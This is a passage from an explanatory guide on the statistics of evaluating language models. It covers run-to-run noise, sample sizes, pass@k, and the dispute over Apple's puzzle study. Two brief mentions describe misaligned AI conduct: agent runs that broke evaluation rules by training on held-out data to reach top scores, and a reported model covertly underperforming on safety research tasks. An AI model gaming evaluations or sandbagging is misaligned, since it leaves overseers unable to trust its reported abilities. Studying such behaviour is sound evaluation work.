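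The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a machine rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

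The order changes because a company's computers process many users' requests together. When there are plenty of requests, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When there are few, the software splits each sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then combines the parts. The rounding therefore depends on how many other people are using the service, which no user can see or control. The effect on the probabilities is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable it can change which one ranks higher, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

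Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same however many requests arrived together, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds with the usual software to 55, and an improved version reduced it to 42. Someone who runs an open-weight model can choose identical outputs over speed, but customers of a commercial service depend on the company to do so.

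*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to get a steadier score, because this changes what the test measures. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right on each one are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Its average score will be 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question right on which its chance was above one half, and its score rises to 75% although the model hasn't changed.

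### How agents turn small differences into failures

An agent takes many steps, so an early difference between runs has more time to grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark that OpenAI later stopped using. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each system's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. The benchmark's faulty tests can't explain this variation, because they were the same in every run.

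Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation, but it lowered the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

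In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied one task in much greater depth. An agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the probability that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six combinations of harness and model 52 times. Scores for a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations were only 0.0095 apart. A comparison of two combinations on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the harnesses apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

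As with different wordings, the total score can stay steady across repeated runs while many individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, describes five repeat runs of one unchanged system. The overall score, out of 100, had a standard deviation of less than one point, but results varied between runs on 16 of the 32 scenarios. The system passed 15 of the others every time and failed one every time.

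The machine an agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that type commands into a computer. Anthropic kept the harness the same and tried six limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

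Part of this was due to fewer crashes. When Anthropic raised the limits to three times the benchmark's recommendation, the share of tasks that failed because of the machine fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra memory made the tasks easier because the agent could install large software packages that would have crashed a smaller machine. Its success rate rose by almost 4 points, while machine failures fell by only 1.6. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, giving the agent five times as much raised the score by 1.54 points.

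Time limits can have a similar effect, since an agent completes fewer steps before the deadline when the model responds slowly. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the service is slower when it's busy, but hasn't measured this formally. Anthropic suggests running tests at different times on several days.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The margin formula from the mango experiment shows how little a short test can establish. For a score of 70% on 100 questions, the 95% margin is

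$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx \pm 9 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the model's success rate on questions of that kind could reasonably be anything from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Comparisons are harder, because both scores vary. Suppose a user suspects that an update has lowered a model's success rate from 70% to 67%, and tests each version on its own set of questions. The user wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of questions for each version is

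$$n = (1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}760$$

where 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and 0.842 from the power. A single customer could hardly have confirmed the 3% drop in Claude Code this way.

Testing both versions on the same questions takes far fewer. With separate sets, one version may do better because it happened to get easier questions. With a shared set that can't happen, and only the questions on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, the formula becomes

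$$n = (1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{d - 0.03^2}{0.03^2}$$

Suppose the old version alone is right on 8% of questions and the new version alone on 5%. Then $d$ is 13% and the user needs about 1,130 questions. If the two versions' results were independent, they would disagree on about 43% of questions, and the user would again need 3,760. Miller makes somewhat different assumptions, gets 969 for a 3-point difference, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

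Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If a tester compares only the total scores of two models that score around 50%, the difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to question-by-question comparisons than the choice of questions does.

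Repeats are a poor substitute for new questions, however, if both cost the same. Take one of Miller's examples, in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a margin of about 3.1 points, while asking 100 questions ten times each costs as much and gives a margin of about 6.2. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers to weigh the number of questions and trials against their budget. Testers who want to estimate a success rate should usually spend on questions first. Repeats become essential when good questions are scarce or when the claim is about consistency.

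Repeating the same questions, however many times, can't show how a model would do on others. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, therefore distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs of each system are enough to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, and about 36 are enough to detect a 1-point gain. Those run counts apply to that benchmark's 500 problems, and a gain there might not appear on 500 new ones. Wang criticizes the makers of Terminal-Bench for error bars that reflect only variation between runs, which makes their results look more general than they are.

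### When 600 answers count as far fewer

In the scheduling example, the enthusiast and the sceptic collected 600 answers, but from only 100 sets of calendars. If one set is hard, the model will probably fail on it in several wordings, so the six answers aren't six independent pieces of evidence. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. When every cluster has $m$ answers and the correlation between answers in the same cluster is $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of about

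$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The average score was 76%, and treating the 600 answers as independent gives a margin of 3.4 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct margin is about 6.4 points.

This mistake can be large in real benchmarks. Miller recalculated the standard error (the margin before multiplying by 1.96) for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. It was 1.34 points when the calculation allowed for the clusters and 0.44 when it ignored them. The remedy is to treat the whole cluster as the unit of analysis, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with rewordings of one question. The same paper cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

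### What ten failures can rule out

Many arguments involve a model that has failed every time. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If all 10 tries fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 26%, and if all 100 fail, it is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer once there are 30 or more. Jo's 0 out of 20 on the plain car wash question is compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The same calculation works for successes, so the five models that answered Wunderlich's question correctly ten times out of ten could each still be wrong up to 26% of the time.

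*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical work in several stages, gave a model called GLM-5.3-Flash three tries at each of 18 tasks of one type, and all 54 tries failed. If the tries were independent, the upper limit on the model's success rate would be about 5%. But they are clustered by task, and we learn much less from three tries at one task than from one try at each of three tasks. If each task counts once, the model might still be able to solve up to 15% of tasks like these within three tries.

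A single success is just as easy to misread. The probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, somebody who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success. A screenshot of that success is therefore weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, unless the person posting it also says how many times they tried. Announcements of mathematical discoveries often omit this number too. Sceptics' examples of mistakes have the same weakness. A model that answers correctly 98% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 tries, and a popular chatbot gets far more than 50 tries a day.

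### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers have a standard measure for each kind of claim. The probability that a model succeeds in at least one of $k$ tries is called pass@k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service tasks, introduced a measure called pass^k for the probability that all $k$ tries succeed, since a company wants every customer to get the right answer. If a model has solved a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the estimates for that task are

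$$\text{at least once} = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{every time} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. A model that has solved a task in 7 of 10 runs has an estimated 99% chance of solving it at least once in three tries, but only a 29% chance of solving it all three times. For a benchmark, the tester averages these estimates over all the tasks.

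We can't work out either number from the average score. One model might always solve half the tasks and never the other half, while another solves every task half the time. Both average 50%. Over five tries, the first solves 50% of the tasks at least once and 50% all five times, while the second solves 97% at least once and 3% all five times.

Real systems lie between these extremes. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks in real software products and gives no credit for a partly correct result.

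| System and test | Tries | At least once | Average | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 on *E-Bench* | 3 | 87.6% | 73.8% | 58.8% |
| Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |

An enthusiast can fairly cite the "at least once" column to claim that Kimi-K3 *can* do these tasks. That column also indicates how useful the model will be where people can easily check answers and discard the failures, for example with a proof-checking program. The "every time" column is the right evidence for a claim that people can rely on the model unsupervised. As with wordings, more tries can only raise the first figure and lower the second, so both should be reported with the number of tries. A company might also care about other kinds of consistency. *Towards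 a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes a similar route each time and whether its costs stay similar.

Retrying helps only if the check on the results is good. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better flight-delay program, even though three attempts were far too few to rank the agents. But they first rejected any attempt that broke the rules about data, for instance by training on the file reserved for evaluation. Ten of the 312 runs broke these rules, including the seven with the highest scores, so someone who ran the agent hundreds of times and posted the best result without checking would probably have posted one from a run that broke the rules.

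### The dispute over small tests

The ± formula assumes that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees only as the number of results grows. With few questions, or a score near 0% or 100%, the formula gives absurd results. A model that gets 9 out of 10 has a range of 71% to 109%, and one that gets 10 out of 10 has a margin of zero, even though ten questions are too few to rule out mistakes on others.

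Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests in which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and shorter tests did worse. For a single score, they recommend either a Bayesian calculation or a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

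$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed score and $n$ is the number of questions. The formula gives an interval of 60% to 98% for a score of 9 out of 10, and 72% to 100% for 10 out of 10.

Miller and Wang both use the ordinary formula, and Wang considers it adequate above about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for large tests, but they argue that nobody can say in advance how large a test must be, and that the alternatives are about as easy to use and never noticeably worse.

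For 70 out of 100, Wilson's formula gives a range of 60% to 78% and the ordinary formula gives 61% to 79%, so the choice of formula rarely changes a conclusion on a test of that size. The choice matters for perfect scores, complete failures, and the ten-problem tests that two people can run by hand. Small tests with clustered questions are harder still, and in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave ranges of the right width. But no formula can make a tiny test precise. For 7 out of 10, Wilson's range is 40% to 89%, so the model might usually fail or nearly always succeed.

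### Signs that a score can't support its headline

Anthropic recommends distrusting leads of under three points on agent benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their setups. Chance alone often accounts for one or two points, and differences between machines can add to that.

Comparing models on one run each can be misleading. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office software. On a task about expense claims, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and then 0.70. A tester who ran each model only once could have concluded that either one was clearly better.

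**The report leaves out the number of tasks.** *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated the same model twice. The scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 points on one with 50 tasks.

**The headline difference is chosen from many.** Twelve models make 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would still show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by counting every comparison, including any the tester might not report.

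A score is less certain when some of the benchmark's tasks were not run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 67% to 71%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

**Some questions are faulty.** OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used software benchmark, are broken. More runs narrow the margin of error around the score but don't correct the error that broken tasks cause.

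## Giving the model a fair chance before concluding that it cannot

A test with sound questions and hundreds of runs can still underrate a model if the tester never finds the conditions in which the model does well. In July 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen wrote, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means running a model on a prompt and reading the output. A reader quoted the remark that month in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter forum discussion of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model.

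In *GPT 3*, Gwern compares a bad prompt to a badly run IQ test. A child rarely gets a high score by accident, but one who is frightened, bored or still learning the language can easily get a low score. GPT-3 at first scored below chance on a benchmark about the meanings of words in context, but better prompts later raised its score above 70%. Gwern therefore wants people to try several approaches and look at where the answers went wrong before they report a failure.

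In one of Gwern's examples, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. They tested the questions in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3. The game's makers had retrained the model on adventure stories and cut its answers short, and the first reply to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

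That is a good objection to the test, but "half" probably overstates it, because Summers-Stay retried only the failures. A model with an even chance on every question will get about half of its earlier failures right on a second try, even with nothing changed. A fair retest also includes the questions the model got right the first time, because it will probably get some of those wrong this time.

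Taken literally, Gwern's rule means nobody can ever show that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try. But some failures are stronger evidence of a missing ability than others. Gwern also tested GPT-3 on parity, which means saying whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave the two answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples the prompt contained. If GPT-3 had some of the skill and the prompt was merely bad, the probabilities would probably have leaned at least slightly towards the right answer.

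### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple, four of them from the GSM-Symbolic team, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models. These are language models trained to write out long working, often called "thinking", before they answer. The researchers gave them four puzzles that a tester can make harder by adding one piece at a time.

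| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents over a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | Mostly 3 pairs |
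| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of $n$ blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to $n$ | Varied; 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 to V3, its counterpart without thinking. Some also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with no tools and at most 64,000 tokens. A program replayed the moves and marked an attempt as failed if any move was illegal.

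Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero, though even 0 out of 25 is compatible with a success rate of up to 11%. Near that size, the models also began to write less working, although most had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put a solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

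The models received methods for two of the puzzles: a complete recipe for the Tower of Hanoi and a trial-and-error search for Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping they still had to find the moves themselves, so their failure there is weaker evidence that they can't follow instructions.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus welcomed the paper and pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the same puzzle with AI in 1957. He also raised the main weakness in the argument, which is that many people make mistakes with eight disks too. He answered that we invented computers to do long, tedious problems for us. That is a reason to want something more reliable than a language model for such work, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason, and if failing at eight disks did show that, the people who fail couldn't reason either.

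### Impossible puzzles and answers that were too long

The first version of the paper included some tests that no model could have passed. A move in Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write down, so the 4,095 moves for twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens, which leaves some room for working within the limit of 64,000. Thirteen disks take about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. In River Crossing, the boat held three people for all the larger puzzles, and with three seats there is no solution for six or more pairs.

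In a revised version in November 2025, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They attribute the second change to a shift in "puzzle dynamics", an indirect way of saying that those River Crossing puzzles have no solution.

They also replied that neither fault explains the main result, and they are right. The eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens to write out, and in failed attempts the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. Most of the models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

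In *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025), Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, reran the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and read the outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without any working. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, regularly refused to attempt the puzzle in the chatbot app and called ten disks "extremely tedious and error prone". Declining to work through a long solution is a simpler explanation for the shrinking amount of working than a barrier to reasoning. It doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, because Chan saw this behaviour only from nine disks up.

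### The rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known reply to Apple was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen supplied the idea and ran the experiments, and Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen later admitted that the reply was "intended as obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). By then it had gone viral, which Lawsen found "kind of scary", according to The Decoder.

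The first version gave the wrong number of tokens per move. It also assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step, which would use up the tokens at about seven disks, very close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't rewrite the list, and the corrected version puts the limit at twelve or thirteen disks. It concedes that the collapse comes well before that limit and argues instead that models cut their answers short, as Chan had seen.

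Models did better when Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced a correct one with "very high accuracy". Lawsen gives no success rates and admits to running too few trials for good statistics. The program is also a famous textbook example, so the models may simply have recalled it. Still, the result shows that they had the method available in some form when they failed to write out the moves.

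Enthusiasts cited the comment as a refutation, while Marcus dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The comment's origin doesn't determine whether its arguments are correct. The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and Apple has since removed those puzzles, but the original argument about tokens was wrong.

Lawsen also wrote that the models got zero marks for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but presented no transcript of a model doing so. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable River Crossing puzzles without tools, and it sometimes declared them "logically impossible". So even if a model had called the six-pair puzzle impossible, that would be weak evidence that it had worked this out.

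### The replication in Madrid

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the two most disputed puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials of each setting. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and shared a memory did worse, struggling from four disks. In most of those trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

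The results on River Crossing were very different. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat with four seats, which takes almost 200 crossings. The hardest settings were four and five pairs in a boat with three seats.

A boat with four seats allows an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeated until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their agent, so the rule can't be broken. With three seats there is no such routine, and the solver has to search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, and a graph that shows only the number of pairs can be misleading.

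Gemini also had little trouble with two-seat boats, although most of the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs and a boat that size. Apple had presented those failures as signs of a more general limit. They were real, but they seem to have been specific to particular models.

The stepwise test shows that a shortage of tokens wasn't the only cause of the Tower of Hanoi failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the rest partly to "cognition limitations". But the model still had to get all 255 moves right to solve eight disks, even when the moves were split among many prompts.

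### Ten disks and 1,023 moves

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, however long the puzzle is. The chance that it makes $m$ moves in a row without a mistake is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^m$$

The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ moves. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right will get them all right only $0.999^{1023} \approx 36\%$ of the time.

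| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Khan and colleagues criticised Apple for leaving out this comparison. It would have been useful, because a small, constant chance of error on each move produces a curve much like the one Apple reported. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took around 100 moves. If a model solves half of the seven-disk puzzles, its accuracy per move is about 99.5%. At that accuracy it would solve 25% of the puzzles with eight disks, 6% with nine and 0.4% with ten. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed.

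Several of Apple's other findings fit this explanation. If a model can use the method but occasionally makes a mistake, putting the method in the prompt won't help much. The first mistake should also come after a similar number of moves in any long puzzle, and so after a smaller share of the solution as the puzzles grow. Shojaee and colleagues observed that the first mistake with ten disks came about a tenth of the way through. They correctly took this to show that the models hadn't run out of tokens, but it isn't evidence against occasional small errors.

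They were also surprised that a model sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks after getting past move 100 with ten. At 99.5% accuracy per move, roughly one attempt in four would fail within 50 moves whatever the number of disks, so a few such cases are unsurprising. If attempts with twelve disks fail sooner on average, the error rate per move has risen, and the missing working that Chan noticed is a likely cause.

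One version of the small-errors explanation is that R1's mistakes come from the random choice of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running R1 at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. R1 then failed at eight disks, which it had previously solved 18% of the time. So the random choice wasn't the main cause of its mistakes, but a model can still make occasional mistakes without it.

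River Crossing doesn't fit the explanation. To succeed less than 5% of the time on an 11-move puzzle, a model would have to get more than 23% of its moves wrong, which is not a small error rate. Apple printed part of one attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a puzzle with only two pairs. The model repeatedly rejected legal moves because it misapplied the rule about agents, then submitted a solution that broke the rule on the third move. (Apple's note on that move puts the offending pair on the wrong bank.) This is the paper's best evidence for a failure of reasoning, and it comes from one of the shortest puzzles.

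### Telling small errors from a missing method

A tester can check for this by predicting the results on long puzzles from the results on shorter ones. If a model solves 99% of eight-disk puzzles, it should solve about 96% of ten-disk puzzles at the same error rate per move. If it solves none of the ten-disk puzzles, the error rate can't have stayed the same, and the tester should look for another reason, such as a refusal or a method that works only for small puzzles.

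*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this check. The models had to write the first $c$ moves for ten disks, with the labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed for large $c$, and the curve matched a formula for small random errors that build up. The paper concludes that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning. The good fit doesn't prove this, since another process might produce a similar curve. But the shuffled labels make it hard to argue that the models were only reciting a memorised solution.

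Testers can also ask for one move at a time. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has them write down each move and the resulting position. A wrong move from a correctly recorded position means the model misapplied the strategy, and a wrong position after a correct move means it failed to track the pieces. In one setting, the model is shown only the current position, without the history. A model that chooses well in that setting but fails on the full puzzle can apply the strategy but has trouble doing so consistently over the whole puzzle.

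The table above assumes a constant error rate, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that accuracy per step varies over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes. The table is therefore a baseline for comparison, and a departure from it doesn't by itself show that the model has no method.

The same paper shows why a limit caused by small errors is unlikely to stay in one place. With a constant accuracy of $p$ per step, the longest task that a model completes half the time has

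$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. That is 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the task ten times longer, or adds about three disks to the tower. On a test of single steps, the last of those improvements would raise the score by less than one point.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and reports that performance also collapsed sharply on the longer ones. It attributes the collapse both to errors that compound with every move and to a limit on how much of the position a model can track. Errors that compound at a steady rate would make performance decline along the curve in the table, while a limit on tracking would produce good results up to some length and very bad ones beyond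 it.

### How to test a claim that a model can't

The tester should solve every item before running the model. A short program can search all the positions in River Crossing, and would quickly have shown that six pairs can't cross in a three-seat boat. The tester should also count the tokens in a correct answer and leave room for the working. The prompt and the grading also have to match. According to Lawsen, Apple's prompt for Blocks World asked for the shortest solution, but the grader accepted any valid one, so the models may have been working on a harder problem than the one being graded.

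Which tools to allow depends on the claim being tested. Shojaee and colleagues compare their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. Such a ban suits a claim about the model alone but not one about AI products. When Khan and colleagues let o4-mini use Python, it solved the puzzle with five pairs and three seats that it had failed without tools.

Allowing tools didn't make the test trivial. Given 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, GPT-4o used Python to carry out a faulty plan and submitted an answer that broke the rules. With the same tool, o4-mini simulated its first plan, found that it failed, and replaced it with one that worked. These few conversations don't establish how often either model would succeed.

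Next, both sides should agree on a budget for elicitation. Without one, a sceptic can stop after the first bad prompt, and a defender can ask for one more attempt forever. For a puzzle test, the agreement might read:

> Each side may spend 15 hours and $300 developing a prompt on 40 practice puzzles. We will then run both prompts on 100 new puzzles, three times each, with no tools and 64,000 tokens per attempt. A prompt may explain the rules and describe a general method but may not contain moves for any test puzzle. We will report refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong answers.

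The practice puzzles matter because a prompt adjusted on the test puzzles will look better than it is. The rule about moves prevents the defender from supplying the ability the test is meant to measure.

After the runs, somebody has to read the failed outputs. A model scores zero at nine disks whether it loses track of the disks or says the job is too long, and Chan could tell which had happened only from the outputs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two models failed at the benchmark's unfamiliar games. Opus 4.7 settled early and confidently on a wrong theory of the game. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but in one game it identified the mirror effect and then drifted through comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and other games without acting on it. If GPT-5.5 was playing on the standard harness, which discarded a model's reasoning between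 moves, the harness may have caused some of that drifting.

A refusal is evidence of what the model does by default. To investigate whether it could have done the task, the tester can ask again more firmly, split the task into parts, or explain why it must be done in full. Models can also perform below their ability without refusing, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

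Finally, a defender of the model should get to try, with the same budget and limits as the sceptic, on puzzles that neither side has seen. Defenders have a strong motive to find a prompt that works, and they often know tricks that a sceptic doesn't. Success refutes the claim that the model can't do the task, while failure makes the negative result much stronger.

### When "you didn't try hard enough" stops being a fair reply

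We can estimate how much stronger. Suppose a model has the ability, and each serious new approach has a 30% chance of bringing it out. If the approaches are independent, the probability that ten of them all fail is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 3\%$$

The false-fail rate of the whole effort is the chance that every approach fails even though the model can do the task. Someone who starts out 90% confident that the model can do it should drop to about 20% after ten independent approaches fail, compared with 86% after one. Ten similar prompts by one person are far from independent because they share that person's blind spots, so it helps if people on the other side of the dispute contribute some of the approaches.

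The complaint about effort is fair when it names something specific that the claim allows and the testers didn't try. "Give it room for the working" and "let it run code" were both fair replies to Apple, at least for some claims, and anyone could test them. The complaint stops being fair once the defender has used the agreed budget and failed, or when the only suggestion left is to try harder. It is also irrelevant if the claim is about ordinary use. If a model schedules meetings correctly only after an expert has worked on the prompt for two days, it can do the task, but most offices still can't rely on it.

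Anyone who claims that a task is impossible for every language model has to keep considering the complaint that the models weren't given a fair chance, because a single success would refute the claim. Chan thinks that a claim of a fundamental limit needs either a mathematical proof or a strong trend in the evidence, plus an argument for why researchers won't overcome the limit. Results from four puzzles and a handful of models from early 2025 fall well short of that standard.

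Tests published in 2025 do support a narrower claim. Without tools and with at most 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini almost never wrote out a complete correct solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, even when given the method. That would matter to anyone who planned to have one of these models carry out a thousand steps without tools and with nobody checking. Anyone who disputes the claim has to produce correct solutions from those models under the same limits.

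## Making a reported success checkable by outsiders

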